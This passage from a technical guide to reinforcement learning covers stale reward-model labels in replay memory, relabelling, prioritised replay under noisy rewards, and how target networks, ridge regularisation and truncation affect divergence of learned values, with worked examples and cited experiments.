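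Stale labels can do harm even when successive models agree about which action is better. Reward models often learn from a person's preferences between two short clips of behaviour. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, use the standard formula for this, in which the probability of preferring clip 1 is:

exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)]

If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the predicted preferences don't change. The preferences therefore don't fix the overall level of the rewards, and two equally good models can differ by a constant. Suppose the old model scores action A 0.6 and action B 0.5, while the new one scores them 0.1 and 0. Suppose also that the agent has mostly taken A lately and mostly took B earlier, so 90% of A's labels are new but only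 10% of B's are. A's labels then average 0.15 and B's average 0.45, so the agent prefers B even though both models rank A higher.

### Relabelling and its alternatives

The most direct remedy is to relabel the whole memory whenever the reward model changes. In the example, this takes 100,000 predictions every 20,000 steps, or five per step. That requires little compute if the scorer is a small network but a lot if it is a large language model, and a person could not score that many. The memory must also store everything the reward model takes as input, which may be a sequence of frames rather than a single state.

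PEBBLE is the best-known system that relabels in this way. Its agent first explores with a reward for visiting unfamiliar states, so the memory starts out full of labels unrelated to the task. A teacher then compares clips, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the system relabels every stored transition each time it updates that model. In the simulated locomotion tasks, the updates came every 20,000 steps.

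Lee and colleagues tested relabelling by training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The teacher was a program that answered 1,400 comparisons according to the true reward, so human error cannot explain the results. Over ten runs, agents with relabelling did significantly better by the true reward than agents without it, and the initial exploration phase improved the results further. Lee and colleagues show the gap only as learning curves for this one task, so the experiment supports relabelling but does not establish how much it helps in general. The experiment also did not compare relabelling with a smaller memory.

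In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) filled the replay memory with 50,000 transitions from a random policy, labelled them all 0, and trained the reward model on the same zeros before any human feedback arrived. On a simulated walking task, they compared relabelling these transitions with keeping the zeros for the whole run. Keeping the zeros hurt performance, even though they were close to correct, because a robot moving at random earns almost no true reward. The evidence is again learning curves from a single task.

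Relabelling makes the labels consistent, but only as accurate as the current reward model. Muslimani and Taylor's method failed when they gave the label 0 to transitions from a fully trained agent instead of random ones. The reward model had learned that good behaviour was worthless, and relabelling with such a model puts the same error into the memory's labels. In another test, they put the zero-labelled random data straight into the memory and continued with ordinary PEBBLE, without first training the reward model on that data. The final return averaged 104 (95% confidence interval ±46), about a quarter of the full method's return.

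A designer who can't relabel can shrink the memory. In the example, a memory of 10,000 transitions holds only current labels during the second half of each interval. But the batches become more alike, and rare events drop out of the memory sooner. If the agent finds the exit of a maze once every 50,000 steps, the memory contains no example of it 80% of the time. No size is best in general. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the effect of larger memories alongside studies in which large memories made agents worse.

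Giving recent transitions more weight is a compromise that keeps rare old events available. In the example, current labels make up 20% of the memory, so each would need more than four times the weight of a stale one to bring the action's average below 0.5. Weighting also has no effect immediately after a replacement, when there are no current labels to favour.

Storing the raw feedback also helps. PEBBLE keeps the teacher's comparisons in a separate dataset. A record that the teacher preferred the second clip remains true when the reward model changes, so the next model can learn from it. The agent can also store transitions without scores and compute each score when it samples the transition, so the labels are never stale. At DQN's sampling rate, this takes eight predictions per step, compared with five for relabelling in the example. With batches of 1,024 at every step, it would take 1,024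 predictions per step, and relabelling would need far fewer.

On-policy learning avoids outdated reward labels by discarding each batch of experience soon after using it. According to Lee and colleagues, this is why earlier work on learning from human preferences used on-policy methods. However, the agent then needs much more experience. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched an agent trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm, while an on-policy alternative with up to 2,100 comparisons did not match its own true-reward counterpart. Relabelled replay does not explain all of this difference, because PEBBLE also had the exploration phase, which improved the on-policy method when Lee and colleagues added it.

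Relabelling is still used. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) trains a DQN using preferences from a language model, which only compares pieces of behaviour. A separate reward model is trained on those comparisons and relabels the full memory at every update, without querying the language model about every stored transition. But the value network has already learned from the old labels, and a later section covers how long their influence lasts.

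### Sampling by the size of the error

Uniform sampling spends much of its time on transitions that the network already predicts well. Schaul and colleagues proposed prioritised replay, which samples more often where the prediction error is large. The error δ is the target minus the current estimate, and the probability of sampling transition i is:

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, with pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

The small constant ε ensures that every transition can still be sampled, and α sets how strongly sampling favors high-priority transitions, with α = 0 giving uniform sampling. Because uneven sampling would change the values the network settles on, each update has a weight proportional to (1/(N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions. The correction is complete when β = 1, and Schaul and colleagues raised β to 1 from 0.4 or 0.5 over the course of training.

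This method raised the median score of Double DQN over 57 Atari games from 111% to 128%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same formula for language models.

The trouble starts when rewards are noisy. Consider an action after which the episode ends, so that the target is just the reward r, with mean r̄. If the estimate is Q, the expected squared error is:

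E[(r − Q)²] = (r̄ − Q)² + Var(r)

Learning can remove the first term, the squared error of the estimate, but not the second, the variance of the reward. Suppose action A has a mean reward of 1, a variance of 0.01 and an estimate of 0.5. Its expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. Action B gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and its estimate is already correct at 1, so its squared error is always 1. Prioritised replay with α = 1 samples in proportion to absolute error, so it picks a transition with B about twice as often as one with A, although only A's estimate can still improve. A verifier that makes random mistakes has the same effect, and the weights in the update don't recover the batches wasted on noise.

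Schaul and colleagues warned about this. They also tried a variant that ranks transitions by error and sets each one's priority to 1 divided by its rank, so that one huge error cannot dominate. The two variants performed similarly in Atari, perhaps because DQN already clips rewards and errors to between −1 and 1. Even with ranking, a transition that is always noisy still gets a high priority.

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, demonstrated the problem using five actions that had the same average reward but different amounts of noise. Sampling by error concentrated on the noisiest action and learned the averages less accurately than their alternative. In a small maze with random rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end, sampling by error kept replaying the noisy squares but still learned faster than uniform sampling,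 so noise does not always cancel the advantage of prioritising.

Their alternative sets the priority to:

pᵢ = ½ log(1 + E/A)

E estimates the part of the error that more learning can remove, and A estimates the noise that will remain. In the example above, with exact values of E and A and natural logarithms, action A gets ½ log(1 + 0.25/0.01) = 1.63, and action B gets 0. In practice, the agent has to estimate both, so Carrasco-Davis and colleagues gave the network ten output heads that each predict a distribution of returns. They compute E from how much the heads disagree with each other and how far they are from the target, and A from the spread of the heads' averaged distribution.

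On 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, the method had a higher median score than prioritised replay. It also beat an agent with the same ten heads that sampled by error, so the extra heads alone don't explain the gain. In a timing test on one game, the ten heads made each iteration 12% slower on a graphics processor and 60% slower on an ordinary processor. Atari scores contain little random noise, so the main evidence about noisy rewards comes from the two toy problems. The method also does not protect against systematic errors. If a reward model gives the same behaviour too high a reward every time, the reward has no variance, and the method can't distinguish it from something the agent should learn.

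Prioritised replay can also fail in games without random rewards, such as the simple control tasks CartPole and Acrobot. Rajakrishnan and colleagues added it to an existing agent and ran ten trials per game. The average score fell from 261 to 19 in CartPole and from −111 to −494 in Acrobot. The researchers mention unstable training, outdated priorities and poor coverage of the memory as explanations from earlier research.

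Their own remedy keeps sampling uniform but stores a second copy of a transition if its reward is positive and the network's uncertainty about it is high. In four of five miniature Atari games, the better of two settings beat the unmodified agent. The results on control tasks are less convincing. In MountainCar, every step gives a reward of −1, so the rule as described never stores a second copy. Yet the average scores were −188 and −190 with the method and −172 without it, a difference that may be due to chance. The rule is also risky with a proxy reward, because a transition with an undeserved positive reward is as eligible for copying as one with a deserved reward.

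### Error-based sampling after a change

Stale labels look like noise to the agent. In the memory with 80% stale labels, the same action has a label of 1 in some transitions and 0 in others, so no single estimate can make both errors vanish. Sampling by error with α = 1 and no correcting weights settles at the value v where the two pulls balance:

0.8(1 − v)² = 0.2v²

This gives v = 0.67, compared with 0.8 for uniform sampling. Prioritising helps a little because the current labels are in the minority and have the larger errors. When 80% of the labels are current, the same calculation gives 0.33, compared with 0.2 for uniform sampling. The stale labels now have the larger errors, so prioritising gives them more influence.

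Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, describe the same effect when the environment itself changes. Once the agent has adapted, its old transitions show the largest errors, so prioritised replay draws them more often. Their method, DEER, looks for a change by training a classifier to tell recent rewards from slightly older ones. It then compares the Q-function before and after the change, and gives old transitions lower priority the more their values have changed. Among new transitions, it prioritises those whose values changed most while the agent is adapting, and afterwards those with large prediction errors.

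Duan and colleagues altered the friction and joint damping of simulated robots halfway through training, with a memory of one million transitions and five runs per method. For a running robot, they varied the size of the change, and 100% was the largest change with which uniform sampling still converged. The average rewards over the 100,000 steps after the change were:

| Size of change | DEER | Prioritised replay | Best other method |
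| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 11,895 | 11,835 | 11,975 |
| 50% | 11,790 | 10,267 | 11,024 |
| 200% | 9,856 | 5,204 | 8,044 |

The methods performed almost equally well with no change, but with the largest change, prioritised replay earned about half as much reward as DEER. The comparison doesn't include uniform sampling, so it doesn't show whether prioritised replay did worse than that baseline.

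These tests changed the physics, not the reward model. A change in friction makes the stored next state s′ out of date, and correcting it requires repeating the action. If only the reward model changes, s′ is still right, and relabelling fixes the stored reward, which is the only wrong value. An elaborate sampling scheme makes more sense when the physics changes.

### Setting the memory size and relabelling frequency

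No experiment described here varies memory size and relabelling frequency together, so the following procedure rests mainly on the arithmetic above.

1. Save the version of the reward model with each label, along with the inputs needed to compute it again. Keep human judgements in a separate dataset.
2. Choose a memory size for the task as if the reward were fixed. It should cover many episodes and usually contain a few examples of the rarest event that matters.
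3. At each reward-model update, score about 1,000 random stored transitions with both the old and the new model. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses a similar measure, the variance of each stored transition's predicted reward across updates. Don't subtract a shift common to all the labels, since a shift does harm when old and new labels mix.
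4. Relabel the whole memory at every update if the cost allows. For a memory of N transitions and an update every K steps, this takes N/K predictions per step. If scoring transitions as the agent samples them is cheaper, do that. Skip a relabelling only if the labels have hardly moved since the last one.
5. If neither is affordable, shrink the memory or update the reward model less often. It takes (1 − x)N steps after an update for the stale share to fall to x, and this should be a small part of K. In the worked example, the ranking is right once x is below 0.5. A memory of 100,000 needs 50,000 steps to get there, but the next update comes after 20,000.
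6. Begin with uniform sampling. If prioritised replay seems worth trying, check whether a few noisy transitions fill the batches, and recompute the priorities after each relabelling. The agent otherwise updates a priority only when it replays the transition, so one whose label has just changed completely may keep a low priority and wait a long time for its turn.
7. Repeat the run with half and double the memory, and compare the resulting behaviour using evidence about the true reward. The proxy return can't settle the choice, because a change of reward model can raise or lower it without any change in what the agent does.

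## Target networks and the divergence of learned values

Relabelling keeps the reward in each training target up to date. But the target also includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, which can grow without limit even when every reward is correct.

### How a weight runs away

In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy described an example with two states and a single weight w. The value estimate is w in state 1 and 2w in state 2. State 1 leads to state 2 and every reward is 0, so the correct w is 0. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1 and the training data contain only steps from state 1 to state 2. The target for state 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, and the update is:

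w ← w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w

The weight grows by 8% per update, or about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. Raising the estimate for state 1 raises its target by 1.8 times as much, so each update widens the gap between them. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that the weight diverges for any discount factor above one half.

The growth depends on all three parts of the "deadly triad": function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. With a table, the estimate for state 2 would not change, and the estimate for state 1 would settle at 0.9 times that estimate. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return of 0, and w would shrink by 10% per update.

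Suppose that state 2 leads back to itself many times before the episode ends. Each update there changes w by 0.1 × 2 × (1.8w − 2w) = −0.04w, a 4% decrease. With one such update for each update of state 1, the weight still grows, since 1.08 × 0.96 = 1.037. With two, it shrinks slightly, since 1.08 × 0.96² = 0.995. An agent that learned on-policy, from its own steps in order, would make far more than two. A replay memory with a different mix of transitions, or a sampling rule that favours state 1, can leave too few updates of state 2 to stop the growth.

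### What the reward has to do with it

In a linear method, the value estimate is a weighted sum of features, xᵀw, where the vector x describes the state and action. Let x′ describe the next state and the action that the policy takes there. Averaged over the training data, the update moves the weights in the direction:

E[ x (r + γx′ᵀw − xᵀw) ] = E[ x r ] − E[ x (x − γx′)ᵀ ] w = b − Aw

The reward appears only in b, which is E[ x r ]. The matrix A depends on the features, the discount factor, the environment's transitions and the mix of training data. If w* is a fixed point, so that Aw* = b, one average update changes the distance from it as follows:

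w − w* ← (I − ηA)(w − w*)

The reward cancels, as it did in the proof for tables. With a small enough learning rate, the distance shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. In the two-state example, A is the single number 1 × (1 − 0.9 × 2) = −0.8, so the distance grows by a factor of 1.08.

Now suppose a faulty sensor reports a reward of 1 in state 1. The fixed point moves from 0 to −1.25, and a weight that starts at 0 reaches about 2,750 after 100 updates. A reported reward of −1 would take it to about −2,750, and a reward of 0.01 to about 27. The growth rate is the same in each case, and repairing the sensor halfway through would not stop the growth. If A were 0.5, the weight would converge whatever the reward, but a proxy reward of 2 in place of a true reward of 1 would move the fixed point from 2 to 4. So for a linear estimate of a fixed policy's value, a fixed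 proxy neither causes nor stops this kind of divergence.

Q-learning computes its target from the next action with the highest estimated value, so the policy it evaluates can change as the estimates change. The reward can therefore affect A indirectly. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022) analyses a task with two states and two actions in which this matters. Action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 to state 2. In state 1 the two actions give rewards of 1 and 2, and in state 2 they give 2 and 4. The four value estimates are w, 2w, 2w and 4w, and the training data contain all four state-action pairs equally often.

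With γ = 0.9, b is 6.25. A is −0.5 when w is positive and 2.875 when w is negative, because the maximum is the multiple of w with the larger coefficient in the first case and the smaller coefficient in the second. The positive rewards push w above 0, where it grows without bound.

Subtracting 3 from every reward makes b equal to −0.5, and w then settles at −0.17. In a continuing task, that shift doesn't change which policy is best. But with a negative w, action 1 looks better in both states, so the agent follows the worst policy, staying in state 1 and earning the original reward of 1 per step. The diverging weight ranks the actions correctly and would have led the agent to the best policy, which is to stay in state 2 and earn 4 per step.

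### What changes in a neural network

A neural network has no constant matrix A, because its gradient changes with its weights. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, analyse the matrix that replaces −A when the policy is fixed:

E[ (r + γQ′ − Q) ∇²Q ] + E[ ∇Q (γ∇Q′ − ∇Q)ᵀ ]

Here Q′ is the estimate for the next state and action, and ∇²Q is the estimate's curvature with respect to the weights. A linear estimate has no curvature, so only the second term remains, and it equals −A. In a network, the first term multiplies the curvature by the prediction error, which contains the reward.

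A one-step task with the estimate Q = w² shows the effect. The update moves w in the direction 2w(r − w²), which is zero at w = 0 whatever the reward. At that point, the matrix is 2r. If the reward is positive, w moves away from 0 towards a correct estimate. If it is negative, w stays at 0. The reward therefore determines whether the point is stable, which it cannot do in the linear case. Fellows and colleagues point out that on-policy data does not guarantee convergence for a network, because the first term can outweigh the second.

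A more flexible function can also help. Van Hasselt and his co-workers changed the two-state example so that the estimates were w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), with both w and u learnable. When they updated both states equally often, the values first rose steeply and then fell back to 0. With γ = 0.9 and state 2 leading back to itself, the average updates are proportional to:

change in w: w(0.4 + 0.3u − 0.2u²)

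change in u: w²(0.6 − 0.2u)

Starting from u = 0, both w and u grow. Once u passes 2.35, w starts to shrink. A larger u makes the two estimates more alike, so raising one no longer raises the other by nearly twice as much.

### Freezing the target

With a target network, the next state's value comes from θ, an older copy of the weight. In the original two-state example, the update becomes:

w ← w + 0.1 × (1.8θ − w)

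While θ stays fixed, this is ordinary regression towards a fixed number, and w approaches 1.8θ. The agent then copies w into θ and starts again. After a full fit, each refresh therefore multiplies the weight by 1.8. If the agent refreshes sooner, the growth depends on the number of updates in between:

| Updates between refreshes | Growth per refresh | Growth over 100 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
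| 1 | 1.08 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 66 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.8 |

Freezing the target slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. Refreshing the target every 100 updates looks safe over the first few hundred updates, but after 3,000 the weight has grown by a factor of more than 40 million.

In other cases, a frozen target is enough to prevent divergence. Chen and colleagues consider Baird's well-known example, which has seven states, two actions and 14 weights, and in which ordinary Q-learning diverges. Because there are as many weights as state-action pairs, the network can match any set of targets exactly. A full fit is then equivalent to updating every entry of a table, which shrinks the largest error by the factor γ. In the example with w and 2w, the fit to state 1 is also exact, but it changes the estimate for state 2 as well.

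Regression minimises the average squared error over the training data, whereas the Bellman update is guaranteed to shrink only the largest error. A fit that is good on average can therefore be bad enough in one state for the errors to grow from one refresh to the next. This happens in the task with rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 4, where each full fit turns a positive w into 1 + 1.08w. Chen and colleagues confirmed in simulation that a target network does not prevent divergence in this task.

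### Adding ridge regularisation

Ridge regularisation pulls the weights towards zero by subtracting λw inside the update. Weight decay in deep learning does essentially the same. In the two-state example, a full fit with ridge regularisation gives w = 1.8θ/(1 + λ), so the weight shrinks at each refresh if λ is above 0.8. With λ = 1, it falls by 10% each time.

In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved that linear Q-learning converges with this combination. Their target network moves a small step towards the main network after every update, and two projections pull back any weights that leave a large ball around zero. The projections ensure that the target moves slowly enough for the main network to keep up with it, though in practice they seldom change the weights.

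The theorem assumes bounded, linearly independent features and a finite Markov decision process. The learning rates must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, with the target network's rate shrinking faster than the main network's. The agent's policy may change as it learns, but it must keep exploring and vary smoothly with the value estimates, which rules out a policy that switches abruptly to the action with the highest estimated value.

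Ridge regularisation could stabilise the evaluation of a fixed policy without a target network. Zhang and colleagues explain that this argument does not extend to Q-learning, because the maximum over actions makes the stability matrix change with the weights. Freezing the target moves the maximum out of the regression, so the main network always solves a well-behaved problem.

The drawback is that regularization changes the fixed point. The weights converge to a solution of (A + λI)w = b, where A and b depend on w in Q-learning. Suppose that state 1 in the two-state example has a reward of 1 and state 2 still has a reward of 0. The true value of state 1 is 1, but the weight settles at 1/(λ − 0.8), which is 5 for λ = 1 and 10 for λ = 0.9. The estimate is therefore five or ten times too high, even though the reward is correct and the weight converges.

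Chen and colleagues object that the method effectively lowers the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a state that always leads back to itself with a reward of 1 has a true value of 10. With λ = 0.1, the estimate settles at 1/(1 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 5, because the effective discount factor falls to 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82. A reward ten steps away then counts for 13% of its size instead of 35%, so the agent may choose a small early reward over a larger later one. This happens even when the values are stored in a table, where ordinary Q-learning would have found the right values.

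However, an unregularised fixed point can be worse. In a two-state example by Kolter, the features can represent the true values almost exactly, but the error at the fixed point becomes arbitrarily large as the share of training data from one state approaches about 71%. Zhang and colleagues found that the error still spiked with a regularisation weight of λ = 0.01 but stayed bounded with 0.02 and 0.03.

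They leave open whether the ridge term is necessary and how small it can be. In their tests on Baird's example, averaged over 30 runs, the methods with a target network converged even with λ = 0, while the standard methods diverged even with mild regularisation. Chen's example shows that a target network alone is not always enough. The proof does not extend to neural networks, because their regression problem is not linear.

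### Truncating the next state's value

Chen and colleagues stop the growth by limiting the target network's value estimates. For rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm clips each next-state estimate to within ±1/(1 − γ) before using it in a target, where 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return.

Suppose w starts at 1 in the two-state example and the limit is 10. Successive full fits give 1.8, 3.24 and 5.83. State 2's estimate is then 11.66, which the algorithm cuts to 10, so the next fit gives w = 0.9 × 10 = 9. After that, w stays at 9, so it is bounded, but the correct value is 0.

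The theorem excludes this case by requiring the agent to visit every state and try every action there. It also assumes linear estimates, a finite decision process, a small enough learning rate and enough updates between refreshes. The expected error is then at most the sum of four terms. One comes from the starting estimates and shrinks by a factor of γ at each refresh. Two come from the imperfect fit between refreshes, and a smaller learning rate with more updates can make them as small as desired. The last is the approximation error divided by 1 − γ.

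The approximation error is the largest amount by which the fitted and truncated estimate can miss the target anywhere. With γ = 0.99 and an approximation error of 0.5, the bound allows an error of 50 in values that cannot exceed 100. Here the theorem rules out divergence but gives little assurance that the agent ranks its actions correctly. If the values are stored in a table, the approximation error is 0 and the estimates approach the optimal values, which the ridge method cannot guarantee.

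The number of samples needed for an error of ε beyond that term grows roughly as 1/ε². The bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which increases 10,000-fold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

Adding the same truncation to a neural network takes a few lines of code and also bounds the targets. The convergence proof does not apply, because it relies on the main network solving a linear regression between refreshes. A deep network may stop at a poor fit, or fit the training states well and others badly.

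### Setting the limits for a proxy

The truncation limit has to suit the reward the agent receives. If the proxy always lies between −c and c, the values lie between −c/(1 − γ) and c/(1 − γ). When episodes last at most T steps, the tighter limit c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) applies. For c = 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 50, this limit is 39.5 instead of 100.

If the limit is too low, the agent can no longer tell good states apart. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 15 and another to a state worth 12, while the limit is 10. Both states then count as 10, so the worse action looks better if its immediate reward is just 0.1 higher. If the limit is too high, the learned values stay finite but can still be far from correct. In the two-state example, the weight settles at 0.9 times the limit, so a limit ten times higher makes the error ten times larger.

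A reward model's outputs often have no natural range, and training on comparisons doesn't fix their level. A designer can subtract a reference level from the rewards, clip the result to between −c and c, and derive the value limit from c. For example, if 99.9% of the rewards in the replay memory lie between −3 and 3, she could set c to 3, which gives a limit of 300 for γ = 0.99.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy if episode length varies, as in the finish-or-idle task. Clipping hides differences between very good outcomes, as it did with DQN's game scores, but it also limits what the agent can gain from an extreme error in the reward model. The designer should log how many rewards and how many next-state values reach their limits, and check the limits again after replacing the reward model.

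A practitioner who would rather not clip the rewards can base a limit on the largest reward seen so far plus a margin, and raise it whenever a larger reward arrives. This limit is provisional because the agent may later find a state that the proxy rewards far more.

Clipping the prediction error, as DQN does, limits the size of each update but not their total, so learned values can still diverge. In the two-state example, with errors clipped to between −1 and 1, a large w grows by 0.1 per update instead of 8%, but it still grows without limit.

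### Convergence with a fixed learning rate

Fellows and colleagues treat the k updates between two refreshes as one large update of the target network, which lets them study nonlinear estimates. They find that refreshing every k updates does not make an unstable method stable if the learning rate shrinks to zero, but can if the learning rate is fixed, as it is in most deep agents. As k grows, the large update behaves less like an ordinary bootstrapped step and more like a full fit. If full fits bring the weights closer to a fixed point, the method converges to a region around that point when the learning rate is small enough and k is large enough. Noise in the data keeps the weights moving within that region, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the region.

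In a test on a version of Baird's example with a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01, the learned values diverged when the target network was refreshed after every update, or every 5 or 10, and converged when it was refreshed every 500 updates or more.

The result assumes independent samples, limited noise, and updates that change smoothly with the weights. It also assumes the weights stay in a region where full fits converge and where the regression loss curves upwards in every direction. A large network can easily violate the last condition, because some changes to its weights barely affect its outputs. The analysis covers evaluating a fixed policy, whereas the policy in deep Q-learning changes with the estimates.

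Fellows and colleagues propose an extra regularising term for cases in which full fits do not converge. The term is zero when the two networks are equal, so unlike an ordinary ridge term, it does not move the fixed point. But it does not make the example with w and 2w converge. If H is the curvature of the regression loss, a full fit with this term multiplies the weight by (H + 0.8)/H. Without the term, H is 1 and the factor is 1.8, as before. A larger H brings the factor closer to 1 but never below it. A negative H can bring the factor's size below 1, but then the updates between refreshes diverge. Their guarantee therefore requires conditions that this example cannot meet.

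### How often deep Q-networks diverged in 2018

Van Hasselt and his co-workers examined whether ordinary deep Q-networks behave like such examples. They varied the way the agent computed its targets, the number of real rewards it added up before bootstrapping, the strength of prioritised replay and the size of the network. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times on each of 57 Atari games, for 57,456 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, long enough to see how the values developed but too short to reach the best possible scores.

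The experiments clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. A run counted as "soft divergence" if the magnitude of any value estimate exceeded 100. A later section uses the same bound to check a live run.

No run's values grew too large for the computer to represent, but many went far past the ceiling. This happened in 61% of runs of Q-learning without a target network, and in 33% of runs of a variant that reduced overestimation but still took its values from the network being trained. The two methods that took their values from a target network were the most stable. With one of them, the double estimator, values went far past the ceiling in about 10% of runs at every network size.

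The other settings mattered as much. For Q-learning without a target network, the rates were:

| Change | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | 94% | 21% |
| Larger network instead of small | 53% | 67% |
| Strong prioritised replay instead of uniform sampling | 52% | 77% |

Summing more real rewards before bootstrapping helps because the estimate at the end counts for less. After ten steps at γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90. That is a small reduction for one update, but an error now passes through far fewer bootstrapped steps to travel the same distance. The effect of network size surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to behave more like tables.

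Estimates often rose above a million and then came back below 100, much as in the example with the extra weight u. Runs with unrealistic values tended to score badly, but some with values around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions correctly. The largest networks had the most unrealistic values and the best scores.

The study does not show that the high values caused the low scores, since the same settings could have affected both. Its ceiling for stable values was also generous, so a run that estimated 90 where the true value was 5 would count as stable. And because all the rewards came from games and lay between −1 and 1, the rates are weak evidence about a reward model with an unknown range or occasional extreme outputs.

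### Stable targets or recent ones

An older target is more stable but takes longer to reflect what the network has learned. In the corridor with an exit reward, a table trained with a frozen target passes the reward's effect back by at most one square per refresh. The 2018 study refreshed its target networks every 2,500 steps, so at that rate the effect of a reward 20 squares away would take about 50,000 steps to arrive. A network can spread the effect faster by generalising between states. When the reward drifts, this delay adds to the delays discussed in a later section.

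Practitioners call DQN's copying at fixed intervals a hard update. Many agents for continuous control use soft updates instead, which move the copy a little after every step:

θ ← τw + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.005, a common setting, half of the target network's content comes from roughly the last 140 updates. Soft updates avoid the sudden jump at each refresh, but the learned values can still diverge. In the two-state example, the weight grows by about 0.4% per update with this setting.

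Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, keep the target network but skip transitions on which its age seems to matter. For each transition, they compute the prediction error twice, using the current network for the next state's value to get δ, and the target network to get δ̄. The alignment score is 1 if both errors have the same sign and δ is at least as large as δ̄. Otherwise it is:

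|δ| / (|δ| + |δ − δ̄|)

Suppose the present estimate is 5 and the older network gives a target of 7. If the current network gives a target of 8, the score is 1, because a move from 5 to 8 covers the whole move from 5 to 7. If it gives 6, the score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and if it gives 4, the score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The agent draws a batch twice the normal size and trains on the half with the highest scores.

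The method raised Double DQN's peak score in eight of ten Atari games. The median gain was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 99%, and training took about 3% longer. Doubling the batch size did not help, so the extra data alone do not explain the gain. The method also learned faster in five of six continuous-control tasks, but training on these tasks took 18% longer.

The score does not protect against a wrong reward. Both errors contain the same r, so it cancels in δ − δ̄, while a large false reward increases |δ|. In the example with targets of 7 and 6, a false reward that adds 10 to both raises the score from 0.5 to 11/12 = 0.92. Such a filter could therefore favour transitions with large reward errors. Pleiss and colleagues used ordinary benchmark rewards in their experiments, so they did not test this.

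### Whether an agent still needs a target network

Pleiss and colleagues call target networks the de facto standard in value-based reinforcement learning, but note that several researchers claim to have made them unnecessary. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, presented streaming methods in 2024 that learn from each transition as it arrives, without a replay memory, batches or a target network. The training data of such an agent follow its current behaviour more closely, like the data that shrank w in the two-state example. The agent also stores no rewards that could become outdated. But it can't reuse rare experience, and it is still off-policy if it explores while learning about the greedy policy.

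Another approach is normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a standard size. In the two-state example, rescaling each feature to length 1 would turn the features 1 and 2 into 1 and 1. Both states would then have the value w, and the update would be 0.1 × (0.9w − w) = −0.01w, which shrinks the weight without a target network. However, the network could no longer distinguish the two states. A real network has many features and can keep states distinct by the pattern of those features, but this difference also means the calculation does not prove that normalisation always works.

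Pre-training can give the network sensible values before it starts to learn from its own behaviour. *Pre-Training Deep Q-Networks Eliminates the Need for Target Networks* (Lindström, Ramaswamy and Grinnemo, 2025) describes a DQN that was trained on stored expert behaviour and then continued training in the CartPole game without a target network. Success meant balancing the pole for all 500 steps in 1,000 consecutive episodes. After 200,000 pre-training steps, the agent reached this standard at episode 1,159, compared with episode 3,021 for an agent with a target network but no pre-training. After only 150,000 pre-training steps, it had not succeeded by episode 10,000.

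This is weak evidence for the claim in the title. The faster agent was pre-trained on expert data and had no target network, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. An agent with the same pre-training and a target network might have been faster still. Lindström and colleagues tested one simple game and report no repeated runs. Their episode counts also exclude pre-training.

Their reward also shows how easily a proxy can go wrong. They say it is highest when the cart is in the middle and the pole is upright, but the formula as printed adds (1 − φ) and (5 − x), where φ is the pole's angle and x is the cart's position. Without absolute values, the reward increases as the cart moves left. The comparison between agents remained meaningful because it was based on how long each agent balanced the pole, not on this reward.

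The 2018 study offers a better argument that target networks are not always necessary. Its best-scoring combination was a large network with uniform replay, ten-step returns and no target network. The longer returns had already removed much of the risk of divergence, and the agent benefited from more recent value estimates. But in the same study, the values learned by one-step Q-learning without a target network exceeded the ceiling in 94% of runs.

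The case for a target network is therefore strongest when an agent bootstraps after every step, learns from a large memory of old behaviour and samples that memory unevenly. The case is weaker for an agent that uses long returns and recent data. An agent that learns from complete returns, as in the basic REINFORCE rule, has no bootstrapped target to stabilise. Someone who wants to remove the target network from an existing agent can compare several runs with and without it, keeping the pre-training, return length and replay settings the same, and judge the finished agents by a measure other than the proxy reward.

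## Double estimators and errors that both estimators share

A target network or a truncation limit can keep value estimates bounded, but the estimates may still be too high. Q-learning takes the maximum over estimates that all contain some error, and the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error is positive.

### Why the maximum is too high

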